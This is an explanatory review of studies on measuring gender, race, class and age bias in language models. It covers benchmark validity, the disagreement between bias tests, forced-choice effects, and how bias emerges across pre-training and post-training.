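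Most of the moral disagreement concerns the step from the background concept to the definition. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, propose that researchers specify the benefit or harm at stake, the "morally arbitrary" factors that should not affect it, and the "morally decisive" factors that can justify a difference. A system is then fair if

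F(b ∣ s, d) = F(b ∣ s′, d)

where F is the distribution of the benefit b, d stands for the decisive factors, and s and s′ are any two values of the arbitrary ones. In words, people with the same decisive factors must have the same prospects.

In hiring, qualifications should affect the decision and sex should not, but it is less clear whether career breaks should. Suppose a model invites 40 percent of applicants with unbroken employment and 20 percent of those with a career break, whatever their sex. If 30 percent of women and 5 percent of men have had a break, the model invites 34 percent of women and 39 percent of men. Someone who thinks career breaks should count will call the model fair, because men and women with the same record have the same chance, while someone who thinks they should not will object to the gap of 5 percentage points.

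The test in the table changes only the name, so it would not detect that gap, and an employer worried about career breaks would get a misleadingly reassuring result.

Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a test, without first defining the concept explicitly. Their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which compare stereotyped sentences with altered versions. The crowdworkers for both tests had only a broad definition of a stereotype, so they had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one. An explicit definition would also let people who don't write software object to it. For instance, people with disabilities might point out that a test for demeaning text doesn't cover the habit of calling them "inspirational".

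Tests of bias in language models have recently done badly on three measures that social scientists use to check a test. A test's results should resemble those of other tests of the same concept (convergent validity), differ from those of tests of unrelated concepts (discriminant validity), and predict related events outside the test (predictive validity).

### Ten tests on ten models

*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of ten tests of occupational gender bias on ten leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. The models answered multiple-choice questions in some tests, and in others wrote reference letters, described an imaginary worker or chose between two equal job candidates. The researchers converted the results to a common scale, on which positive scores favour men or match a stereotype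 and negative scores favour women. They rebuilt all the tests, so their versions may not behave exactly like the originals.

BBQ could not distinguish between the models because nearly all of them correctly answered "unknown" to its ambiguous questions nearly every time. The same was true of BiasAsker, which prompts models to compare groups directly. Guey and colleagues report that the other eight tests all detected bias.

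This conclusion is convincing for five of the eight tests. For each test, the researchers took the absolute value of every model's score, averaged these values and checked that the average was above zero. Noise alone can make this average positive, even if no model is biased. If one unbiased model scores 0.05 and another −0.05, the average score is zero but the average absolute value is 0.05. Five tests had sizeable scores, mostly with the same sign. In the other three, which used reference letters, yes-or-no decisions and the tone of free text, the average score across models was within 0.04 of zero.

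Guey and colleagues then checked whether the eight tests ranked the models alike, using a statistic called Kendall's W. If m tests each rank n models, add up the ranks that each model receives, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

W is 1 if all the tests rank the models in the same order and 0 if every model has the same rank total. If three tests rank three models in the order A, B, C, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, so S is 18 and W is 1. If one of the tests reverses the order, the totals become 5, 6 and 7, S falls to 2, and W falls to 0.11.

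Guey and colleagues got a W of 0.07, with a p-value of 0.83, so the eight tests agreed no better than chance. Random rankings would give an average W of about 0.12. The rankings cover nine models, because Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose between job candidates. The result would have been statistically significant if W were above 0.23, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.12 between pairs of rankings. With so few models, the result makes strong agreement unlikely but doesn't rule out weak agreement.

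Scores for three of the models show how much the choice of test matters:

| | Describing imaginary workers | Interpreting pronouns | Choosing a job candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.16 | 0.11 | −0.62 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.56 | 0.18 | −0.83 |
| Mistral Large | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.00 |

Mistral Large ranks as the most biased of the ten models on the pronoun test, but as the least biased of the nine that answered the hiring test.

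### Noisy tests or different concepts?

The tests may rank the models differently because they measure different things, or because they measure the same thing badly. Each test had only 12 to 40 items. Guey and colleagues checked how much the rankings depended on the choice of items by splitting each test in half and comparing how the two halves ranked the models. Reliability, which is 1 when the halves agree perfectly, was 0.57 for the pronoun test and 0.56 for the hiring test, but close to zero or negative for most of the others. A test with reliability that low is unlikely to produce the same ranking as another test, even if both measure the same thing.

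The models might also have been too similar to rank, so the researchers added six older or smaller ones, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, which should be easier to tell apart from the rest. The reliability of the test with imaginary workers rose from 0.39 to 0.71, but the rankings from different tests still agreed no better than chance (W was 0.13 for all sixteen models and 0.11 for the six weaker ones alone). Only two of the six tests in this comparison rated the weaker models as more biased.

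Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests probably measure different concepts, but the control supports this less strongly than they suggest. Reliability rose to only 0.22 for BiasLab, a test in which models agree or disagree with opposite statements, and to 0.13 for a survey of workplace opinions. It stayed negative for two other tests, and the researchers did not run the two most reliable tests on the weaker models. Most of the tests in the control were therefore still too noisy for their results to agree, even if they measured the same thing.

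The direction of the scores is better evidence. Models tended to follow male stereotypes when they wrote freely about imaginary workers (average score 0.57) or identified whom a pronoun referred to (0.27). When they had to pick one of two equal candidates, they favoured women, with an average of −0.37, and BiasLab gave −0.38. Random noise would not produce such large effects in opposite directions. Developers may have trained models to avoid favouring men in explicit choices without changing which gender the models give an engineer they write about.

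The same contrast appeared when Guey and colleagues tested for class bias. Models chose the working-class candidate over the elite one in 273 of 278 hiring decisions, but their descriptions of imaginary people mildly favoured the elite. Age did not fit the pattern, because the models favoured younger candidates in the hiring test but showed the opposite preference in BiasLab. Age was also the only attribute for which the tests' rankings of the models agreed better than chance (W = 0.32, p = 0.012). That result is based on seven models and is no longer significant when the tests that barely separate the models are left out, so it may be due to chance.

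Longer tests would reduce the noise. If a test has reliability r, the number of times longer it must be to reach a target reliability t is

k = t(1 − r) / [r(1 − t)]

To reach a reliability of 0.8, the hiring test would need about 38 items instead of 12, and BiasLab about 1,000 instead of 32. These figures are rough because reliabilities estimated from so few items are very uncertain. More items would give each test a stable ranking, but would not make a test of pronouns agree with a test of hiring.

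### Saturation, and what BBQ measures

Whether a benchmark is saturated depends on which models and groups it compares. In Guey and colleagues' gender test, differences between models explained 0.5 percent of the variation in BBQ scores among the ten leading models, and 10.8 percent when the six weaker models were included. BBQ did separate the leading models well on questions about age.

A saturated benchmark can still help detect a new model that does worse than its predecessors. But a good score on it does not show that a model is free of bias, since models that nearly always answer "unknown" on BBQ can favour one sex in a hiring test.

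Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, made a much larger comparison, of 53 models on 56 benchmarks of ability and safety. They discarded four benchmarks as saturated, because the best model beat the median one by less than 5 percent of the possible range. They dropped four more because the scores depended on whether models followed an answer format. For the remaining 48, they calculated how closely each pair agreed on the ranking of the models.

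Benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning and knowledge mostly agreed with one another, but benchmarks labelled as tests of bias often disagreed, and some pairs ranked the models in nearly unrelated or opposite orders. The rankings depended more on a benchmark's design than on the group it concerned. For example, BBQ's questions about gender produced a ranking closer to that of BBQ's questions about race than to those of other gender tests, which would be unexpected if "gender bias" were a single trait of a model.

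How a benchmark is scored has a similar effect. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, having the same answer format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as testing the same concept did. Benchmarks that use a language model as judge agreed especially closely with one another, so some of their agreement may come from the judging.

Desai and colleagues also tested whether BBQ belongs with the bias benchmarks. They calculated its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring the sign of each correlation, and subtracted its average correlation with the other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23. Models that reason well therefore tend to have high BBQ accuracy, whatever their scores on other bias benchmarks.

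A wrong answer on BBQ can come from poor reading rather than bias. If a text mentions only that Maria and John go to the gym, a model that names John as the strong one may be following a stereotype, or it may have failed to recognize that the text doesn't contain the answer. The accuracy figure also includes the longer versions of the questions, which mainly test whether a model can find the answer in the text. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers who announce a new commercial model often report only accuracy, and frequently include no other test of bias.

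In DecodingTrust-Fair, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 from facts that include race and sex. The benchmark scores demographic parity, so a model loses points if it predicts high incomes more often for one group. A model whose predictions better reflect real income differences between groups may therefore score worse. The benchmark's ranking of models correlated more strongly with rankings from knowledge benchmarks than with those from other tests of bias.

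Despite these findings, the benchmarks could still be well made, because bias may have several unrelated parts, each worth measuring. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's health that need not rise and fall together. BBQ's low correlation with the other bias tests also reflects how little those tests have in common, and its correlation with reasoning could be higher because more capable models do better on both. But when a developer reports a rise in BBQ accuracy as a reduction in bias, the model may only have improved at reading comprehension.

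### Judging people one at a time or in pairs

Some tests ask a model about one person, and others make it choose between two. To isolate the effect of this difference, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, rewrote existing benchmarks so that each question came in both forms. The isolated form might be "Should the school hire Mary?", with the answers "yes" and "no". The comparative form asks whether the school should hire Mary or James. They put the names in both orders so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out.

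They measured the result with a parity gap:

PG = (1/|C|) × Σ [P⁺(c) − P⁻(c)]

The sum runs over every case c in the set of test cases C. In each case, one of the two options is labelled "+" and the other "−". P⁺ is the probability that the model answers yes to the "+" option in the isolated form, or chooses that option in the comparative form. The gap is 0 if the model treats both options alike and 1 or −1 if it always favours the same one.

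The core results cover ten open-weight models, and the gaps were usually much larger when models compared people than when they assessed them separately. In DiscrimEvalGen, which has models decide who should receive something desirable, Llama 3.1 70B had a gap of about 0 when it considered men and women separately. When it had to choose between a man and a woman, it chose the woman nearly nine times out of ten, a gap of 0.77. Other models barely changed, and Qwen3.6's gap reached only 0.03.

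Marcuzzi and colleagues describe comparisons as revealing hidden prejudice, but comparisons also magnify small preferences, as the word-list tests do. A model that rates Mary 81 and James 80 out of 100, and would hire anyone above 70, hires both when it judges them separately but only Mary when it has to choose one. The measured gap is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, although the model's preference is one point out of 100 in both.

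The more relevant form depends on how people will use the model. A bank can judge applicants separately if it lends to everyone who qualifies, while an employer with one vacancy has to compare them. The employer could still have the model score candidates one at a time, but would then need a rule for near-ties that doesn't depend on sex.

The two forms gave different results mostly when the question left out facts needed to settle the answer. When the question included those facts, the models usually answered correctly in both forms, and the difference was no longer significant. Most test questions deliberately leave such facts out. A large gap on these questions is therefore weak evidence about how models choose between candidates with clearly different qualifications, though it matters for close choices.

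The direction of the bias also depended on what the question was about. When forced to choose in BBQ's ambiguous scenes, the same models followed stereotypes, with gaps of 0.06 to 0.34. They also overwhelmingly attributed toxic statements to men. Forced choice alone therefore does not explain why models favoured women in Guey and colleagues' hiring test. Models may favour women when asked who deserves a benefit and follow stereotypes when asked who is likely to have done something.

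Marcuzzi and colleagues found that instructions to reason step by step made the comparative gaps larger. For Llama 3.1 70B on DiscrimEvalGen, the gap rose from 0.24 to 0.77. Apsel and Jones, however, found that reasoning sharply reduced stereotyped answers to word lists in GPT and Claude models. Marcuzzi and colleagues tested no closed models, so the difference could come from the models, but it could also come from the task or the kind of reasoning.

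### Neutral answers and claims of randomness

Many tests let a model decline to choose, and some researchers treat frequent neutral answers as a sign of fairness. Marcuzzi and colleagues added the option "Prefer not to answer" and looked only at the cases where a model still chose someone. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model took the neutral option in 88 percent of the DiscrimEvalGen comparisons. In the remaining 12 percent, its parity gap was 0.31, the same as when it had no neutral option.

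Neutral answers reduce the number of people affected, although the researchers conclude that they give a false sense of safety. In 1,000 comparisons without a neutral option, this model would choose one sex about 310 times more often than the other. With the option, it would choose a sex only 120 times, and the difference would shrink to about 37. An audit should report both the share of neutral answers and the gap between the sexes in the remaining answers, because a developer who later discourages neutral answers could bring back the larger difference.

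The option also changed some preferences. On BBQ, the gap among the remaining answers fell by more than 5 percentage points in nine of the ten models, although Marcuzzi and colleagues describe the option's effect as only marginal.

Some models' answers described the choice between two people as random. The researchers checked this by swapping the order of the two people. A random choice would pick the same person half the time, but Llama 3.1 70B picked the same person in 90 percent of the DiscrimEvalGen cases where its wording suggested a random choice. Even with explicit instructions to answer randomly, its parity gap was 0.72.

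Refusals raise a similar problem. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every choice in Guey and colleagues' gender hiring test, and its stated reason was that it could not decide from names alone. Refusing was arguably right, but it removed the model from the ranking. Counting a refusal as a perfect score would reward a model for never answering, so Guey and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately.

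### Chilean surnames

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether models' associations predict their decisions, using surnames from Chile, where some family names are concentrated in the wealthy neighbourhoods of Santiago. The study included ten elite surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones with no known link to status. The rare names were a check on whether models were reacting to status or only to an unusual name.

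In the test of associations, eight models divided 100 probability points among the types of university and school that a person with a given surname might have attended. In the test of decisions, the models scored 192 invented profiles for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile appeared in one version with an elite surname and another with a common surname, with nothing else changed.

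| Model | Extra points for high-status education, elite over common surnames | Effect of an elite surname on decisions, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 |
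| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 |

All the associations were statistically significant except the one for GPT-5.4 Nano. Every model gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than the rare surnames, so rarity does not explain the result.

The effects on decisions were close to zero. A result that is not statistically significant could come from too little data, so Abdullah X set 0.10 standard deviations in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. Five models had effects reliably below that limit. The estimates for the two GPT models were too imprecise to tell whether their effects were below it, and Llama 4 Maverick, the only model with a nominally significant preference for elite names, was borderline.

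In the clearest case, Gemini 3.6 Flash associated elite surnames with prestigious schools more strongly than any other model, but its average decision score changed by only 0.01 points. A prediction based on the association test, that Gemini would favour elite applicants, would have been wrong for these decisions.

Eight models are too few to show whether models with stronger associations generally discriminate more. The correlation between the two measures was 0.201 (p = 0.633). Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, which includes both a fairly strong negative relationship and a very strong positive one. Only a correlation above about 0.71 would have been significant. Abdullah X correlated raw score differences, although the models used the scoring scale very differently. With the standardised effects in the table, the correlation is about −0.19.

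More evidence comes from older systems. Abdullah X cites Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021), who compared association scores with bias in applications across hundreds of trained models and found no reliable correlation. Bai and colleagues did find a link between word lists and decisions in GPT-4, but the decisions closely resembled the word lists.

The surname study also gave the models good reasons to ignore the name. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and the main test specified how much weight to give each. A recruiter's vague request for a "good fit" would leave more room for associations with the name to affect the result. Abdullah X ran a version without the weights and found no significant effect after correcting for the number of comparisons. Abdullah X did not run checks with repeated runs and English prompts because the project had exceeded its $6.75 budget.

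### "Black president" and "White president"

Changing only the word for a group can distort a measurement in a less obvious way. English-language writers in mostly white countries often mention a person's race when the person is not white and leave it out otherwise. They write "Black president" but seldom "White president". Linguists call the form that needs the extra word marked and the default form unmarked.

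Many tests ignore this difference. They take a template such as "A ___ cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons" and fill the blank with the name of each group in turn. Some of the resulting sentences are much less natural than others, even though they look equivalent.

Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, had models label such sentences as positive, neutral or negative. They calculated how often a model wrongly called a positive or neutral sentence negative, then compared each racial group with the average across groups. Models tended to make this mistake more often than average when a sentence mentioned White people, and to wrongly call such a sentence positive less often. Sentences about African Americans often showed a similar pattern. The result held for three sets of templates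 and a range of models, most of them small by current standards.

Kohankhaki and colleagues think this apparent bias against White people is an artefact of marking, which means stating a trait that writers usually leave unstated. A model's training text contains many descriptions of White cartoonists, but few call them White, so a sentence that does is unlike that text. Writers may also be more likely to call people White when they discuss racial conflict, which would give the word negative associations. The researchers found similar irregularities for other groups that writers usually leave unmarked, including in tests of sexuality and gender.

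The explanation is still a hypothesis. A direct test would require training a model on text that mentions every group equally often, which would be expensive. The measured errors are real for sentences that contain the word "White", but it is doubtful whether they show how a model treats white people in general, most of whom appear in text without the label.

Including a version with no label, such as "a cartoonist", is only a partial check, because readers and models may not assume that the cartoonist is white. Names partly avoid the problem because nearly everyone has one. In Rozado's test of choices between people, the small ethnic differences disappeared when the models saw names without a stated ethnicity. The models may have been reacting to the label, or they may have failed to infer ethnicity from the names.

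### What one audit can support

Audits have legal and commercial uses. New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. Guey and colleagues report that buyers increasingly ask which model has the best fairness score. Comparing models in this way requires far more data than detecting a bias in one model.

Suppose an employer tests two models on 1,000 CVs, each submitted once under a man's name and once under a woman's. Model A accepts only the man's version of 40 CVs and only the woman's version of 20, a gap of 2 percentage points with a margin of error of about 1.5. The employer has good evidence that A favours men. For model B the numbers are 35 and 25, a gap of 1 point with the same margin.

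B's measured gap is 1 point smaller than the other model's, but the margin of error on that difference is about 2.1 points, so the employer cannot tell which model is less biased. If the two models' errors are unrelated, reducing that margin to 1 point would take about 4,600 pairs. The employer also hasn't shown that B is unbiased, because its true gap could be anywhere from about 0.5 points in favour of women to 2.5 in favour of men. To support a claim that B's gap is too small to matter, the employer would have to decide beforehand the largest gap that wouldn't matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

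Testing more pairs would settle the comparison only for this task. It would not show which model suggests fairer salaries, writes fairer references or penalises career breaks less. The result might not even hold for interviews if the employer later asked the model to pick the best of five candidates instead of asking a yes-or-no question. The most informative audit would use the employer's own job descriptions, instructions and cut-off, and the employer would have to repeat it whenever the model or any of these changed.

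## When in training do language models acquire group bias?

A language model starts with random weights and no information about any group. It then goes through pre-training, often a shorter mid-training stage on more carefully selected text, and post-training. Some developers of open models publish checkpoints from all three stages, so outside researchers can look for when a bias appears.

### How predicting text teaches stereotypes

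If "she" follows "the nurse said that" more often than "he" does in the pre-training text, a model improves its predictions by raising the probability of "she". It learns this the same way it learns that "Paris" often appears near "France". Pre-training does not distinguish a fact about the world from a prejudice that many writers share.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly a body of text links two words. It compares how often they occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

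PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

Suppose that in a collection of 10,000 sentences, "nurse" appears in 100 and "gentle" in 200. If the words were unrelated, about 2 sentences would contain both. Instead 16 do, eight times as many, so the PMI is log₂ 8, or 3. If "stern" also appears in 200 sentences but shares only 4 with "nurse", its PMI with "nurse" is 1. The difference of 2 means "nurse" appears with "gentle" four times as often, relative to chance, as it does with "stern".

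In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues compared a model's output with its training text. They sampled Dolma, the published pre-training corpus of the open model OLMo 7B, and counted how often 220 occupations shared a sentence with male or female words. Only 28 appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The researchers then had the model, before any post-training, continue neutral sentences about each occupation. The proportions of men and women in its output closely matched those in the corpus, though women were slightly rarer. Two post-trained versions mentioned women more often but still reproduced stereotypes about who does which job.

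### The first 7 percent of pre-training

Comparing a corpus with a finished model does not show when the model picked up a bias. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints saved during training, mostly from two open model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia. They used StereoSet and a revised version of CrowS-Pairs, on which a score above 50 percent means that a model usually prefers the stereotyped sentence.

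In the version of OLMo 2 with one billion weights, the score rose most sharply within the first 130,000 training steps, or 6.82 percent of pre-training. A separate run from the same starting weights, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, shows the beginning of the rise on CrowS-Pairs:

| Training steps | All pairs | Gender | Socioeconomic status | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1% | 56.9% | 47.4% | 20.7% |
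| 5,000 | 54.0% | 61.6% | 64.7% | 40.5% |
| 10,000 | 55.9% | 60.0% | 64.2% | 35.1% |
| 20,000 | 57.7% | 63.4% | 71.1% | 41.4% |

The last row is only about 1 percent of the way through pre-training. The model in the first row has random weights and so has no stereotypes, yet it preferred the stereotyped sentence in only 21 percent of the religion pairs, probably because of features such as how the sentences divide into word fragments. The change from the starting value is therefore more informative than the distance from 50 percent. A religion score of 41 percent is about twice the untrained model's score, even though a score below 50 percent would seem to show a preference against stereotypes.

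The overall CrowS-Pairs score rose while the model was learning to predict ordinary text. Across sets of checkpoints, the score correlated at 0.89 to 0.96 with a measure of how well the model predicts the last word of a passage. This is weak evidence of a connection, because any two quantities that climb early and then level off will correlate strongly.

Comparing individual test items gives better evidence. For each item, Yahia and colleagues calculated the PMI between the group word and the stereotyped word, then subtracted the PMI between the group word and the alternative word. They used a sample of the model's own training text and counted words that appeared within 40 words of each other. They then checked whether the items with the largest differences were also those where the model most favoured the stereotype, after allowing for word frequency and sentence length. This relationship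 was absent before training, became consistently significant from step 2,000 in both OLMo 2 and Pythia, and lasted through post-training. The evidence is correlational, since nobody retrained the models on text without the word pairs.

After the early rise, the overall scores changed little in mid-training and post-training. That finding depends on tests that compare sentence probabilities. The researchers also tried BBQ, the multiple-choice test, but early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer. The two smaller OLMo 2 models also favoured particular answer letters, even after post-training. Because BBQ spreads stereotyped answers evenly over the letters, a model that favours certain letters can get a bias score near zero even when other tests show bias.

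### Random seeds and training data

A random seed is a number that determines a model's initial weights and other chance elements of training. Yahia and colleagues compared ten small Pythia models that differed only in their seeds. All ten showed the same early rise and plateau. Their final CrowS-Pairs scores differed by up to 3.94 percentage points overall, but by up to 19.44 points on physical appearance.

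The researchers take this as a sign that overall scores can hide large differences in particular stereotypes. However, the test has only 72 pairs about physical appearance, so 19.44 points is a difference of 14 pairs. If ten people each tossed a coin 72 times, the gap between the highest and lowest share of heads would typically be about 18 points. The seeds may have changed what the models learned about appearance, but 72 pairs are too few to tell.

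*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found a similar problem in five copies of the language model BERT trained from different seeds. Their combined StereoSet scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those six differed in size, design and training data. A developer could not simply pick the least biased seed, because in the Pythia experiment the seeds with scores closest to 50 percent on CrowS-Pairs were not the ones closest on StereoSet, and the ranking of the seeds kept changing during training.

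Changing the training text had mixed effects. Yahia and colleagues tested 25 models with one billion weights, each trained on a different selection of text but otherwise in the same way. Removing Reddit posts brought the gender scores closer to 50 percent on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the top 10 percent of documents, as ranked by an automatic quality filter, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one collection of web text and lowered it by 1.85 for another. Mixing two corpora did not produce a steady trend:

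| Share of the DCLM corpus (the rest is Dolma) | StereoSet score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 61.92% |

Most of these differences are no larger than those between models trained with different random seeds. In the Pythia experiment, scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet, so two models trained with the same recipe could easily differ by 2 points. The comparison is rough because the Pythia models were smaller, but the researchers tested only one final model per recipe, so they could not separate the effect of the text from chance. They also found that removing any source from Dolma raised the physical appearance score, but this could be because the one model trained on all of Dolma happened to score low.

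These experiments removed whole sources or filtered for general quality. They did not test the effect of removing or rewriting stereotyped passages.

### What post-training leaves in place

Two models can have similar scores but different internal workings, so Yahia and colleagues also examined the activations. One of their examples is "Italy is known for being full of lazy people", paired with a version that replaces "lazy" with "diligent". They ran both sentences through a model and recorded the activations. They ran them again after adding random noise to the numbers that represent "Italy", which disrupts the cue for the stereotype. Then they kept the noise but restored the original activation at one word and one layer, a layer being one of the successive stages of a model's computation. This technique is called activation patching. The recovered share of the preference is

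(restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence in one of the three runs. If the preference is 0.30 normally, 0.10 with noise and 0.25 after the repair, the restored activation recovers 0.15 of the lost 0.20, or 75 percent.

The researchers then repaired a post-trained model with activations from its base model, and vice versa. In small models from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, the other version's activations worked about as well as the model's own, so post-training had left the representations behind these preferences largely interchangeable. Post-training changed the strength of the preferences modestly and in no consistent direction. Stereotypes about professions became 14.1 percent stronger in OLMo 2 and 8.9 percent weaker in Llama 3.2.

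In *Bias Similarity Measurement*, Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026) reached a similar view using 30 models' answers to more than a million prompts. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, mainly made models decline to choose. Two tuned Gemma models answered "unknown" to more than half of the ambiguous BBQ questions on which their base versions had named someone. On a second benchmark, UnQover, which offers two people and no neutral answer, the stereotyped preferences reappeared, especially in smaller models.

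Tuning made some small models more biased on BBQ. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average score on ambiguous questions rose from 12.0 to 15.7 in Llama 3.2 3B but fell from 18.6 to 1.4 in the larger Llama 3.1 8B. The small model also learned to answer "unknown", but mostly where it would otherwise have given an anti-stereotyped answer. For example, if a model gives 60 stereotyped and 40 anti-stereotyped answers, and tuning changes 10 of the stereotyped and 30 of the anti-stereotyped answers to "unknown", 50 of the remaining 60 answers are stereotyped.

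Jeong and colleagues also compared the activations of base and tuned models. Corresponding layers averaged above 0.94 on a standard measure of similarity, where 1 means that two models encode inputs in essentially the same way. They infer that tuning suppresses stereotypes without removing them. The similarity scores are weaker evidence for this than the forced choices, because most of a model's activity has nothing to do with groups, so a change confined to stereotypes might barely affect an overall measure.

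### Does post-training cause the reversed gaps?

Many recent models favour women and Black applicants in hiring tests, which is harder to explain if post-training leaves stereotypes in place. Gao and colleagues attribute this reversal to post-training. They argue that models first reproduced the preference for white names in their pre-training text, that later post-training pushed them toward minority names, and that better methods are now bringing them close to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this account. GPT-3.5 favoured white names, GPT-4o mini favoured Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no significant gap. Race and sex gaps also tended to move together across models, as expected if the same training caused both. But successive models probably differ in their pre-training too, and Gao and colleagues tested no base models.

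A better test gives the same decisions to a base model and its post-trained version. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, did this with ten such pairs, which had to choose between two résumés for jobs in 177 occupations. Each résumé stated the candidate's sex, race and whether they had a disability. Post-training increased the advantage of women by 396 percent and that of Black candidates by 413 percent. It also increased the penalty for disabled candidates by 152 percent. The percentages are so large partly because the original gaps were tiny, as a conversion into the chance of winning against an otherwise identical candidate makes clear:

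| | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Woman against man | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Black candidate against white candidate | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| Disabled candidate against non-disabled candidate | 49.1% | 47.8% |

The base models were also poor at the task. Their choices hardly depended on qualifications, so they could not show much preference for anything. Post-training multiplied the effect of each qualification by between 3.4 and 4.5, the effects of sex and race by about 5, and the effect of disability by 2.5. Relative to qualifications, sex and race gained only a little influence, and disability lost some. Much of the amplification may come from models learning to respond to what is in a résumé, including the lines about sex and race, but applicants face larger gaps whatever the cause.

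Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, ran a similar comparison on ten model families but used names to suggest sex and race, and graduation dates to suggest age. Post-training moved the results by 1.5 percentage points toward Black applicants and 1.1 toward women. The racial shift came almost entirely from two models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4, whose base versions favoured white applicants by about 7 points. Post-training almost eliminated that gap.

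The effect on age was larger and more consistent. Post-training moved the results 3.6 points against older applicants, and eight of the ten models shifted that way. Post-training also made the models agree more about whom to choose. The share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models tended to reject rose from 5.6 to 17.3 percent, mainly because the models had become better at spotting the same qualifications. Among post-trained models, this share was 20.1 percent for older applicants and 14.5 percent for younger ones.

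Wang and colleagues may have found larger increases because the two studies signalled race and sex differently. A model can react differently to the word "Black" in a form than to the name Jamal. The studies also used mostly different models. Together, the studies support a limited version of the post-training hypothesis, in which post-training changes hiring decisions but does not reliably make every model favour the same groups.

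### Which stage of post-training matters

In post-training, the open model OLMo 3 learns first from sample answers (supervised fine-tuning), then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from tasks whose answers a program can check. Bone and colleagues tested the model after each stage. The penalty for older applicants grew from 5.1 to 10.1 points during supervised fine-tuning and barely changed afterwards. Supervised fine-tuning also removed a 2-point advantage for Black applicants, which is the opposite of what the post-training hypothesis predicts. It left a 2.6-point advantage for women unchanged.

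In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had a smaller version of OLMo 3 write stories about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that did not specify the person's sex. Compared with the base model, the odds that the main character was a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after the next stage and 3.14 times after the last. If half of the base model's main characters had been women, the share would have been 70, 73 and 76 percent after these stages. Occupational stereotypes persisted even as the overall share of women rose. The base model continued an opening line while the later versions followed an instruction, so the first increase could partly reflect the change of prompt.

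The sample answers do not obviously explain the shift. They contain only 7.7 percent more female words than male ones, and most of the 15 occupations appear in them mainly with men, so simple co-occurrence would have pushed the model toward men for those jobs. Wang and colleagues also examined the safety examples in the same data. Disability appeared in 4.6 percent of them, against 5.8 percent for gender and 5.1 percent for race, and examples that argued for a group's equality were 34 percent rarer for disability than for gender. This could help explain why women and Black candidates gained but disabled candidates did not, though a comparison of three groups cannot establish a cause. Testing this explanation would require retraining the model with more examples about disability.

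Some of the preference for women also arises before post-training. OLMo 3's base model overrepresented women relative to American employment statistics in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues checked. It also favoured women in Bone and colleagues' hiring test.

### How stereotypes and reversed gaps can coexist

Yahia and colleagues measured the probability a model assigns to a sentence, which depends on what people tend to write. A hiring test measures the model's answer to a request, and post-training directly trains such answers. A model could assign "the engineer forgot his keys" twice the probability of "the engineer forgot her keys" and still pick Mary over James for an engineering job. The occupational tests described earlier found this combination in leading models.

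Size could also matter, since Yahia and colleagues tested no model with more than 13 billion weights, and many of the reversed gaps come from much larger commercial systems. But Wang and colleagues found changes in decisions even in open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, including some from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, which Yahia and colleagues also tested. The kind of test therefore probably explains more of the disagreement than model size does. Running both tests on the same checkpoints would settle the question.

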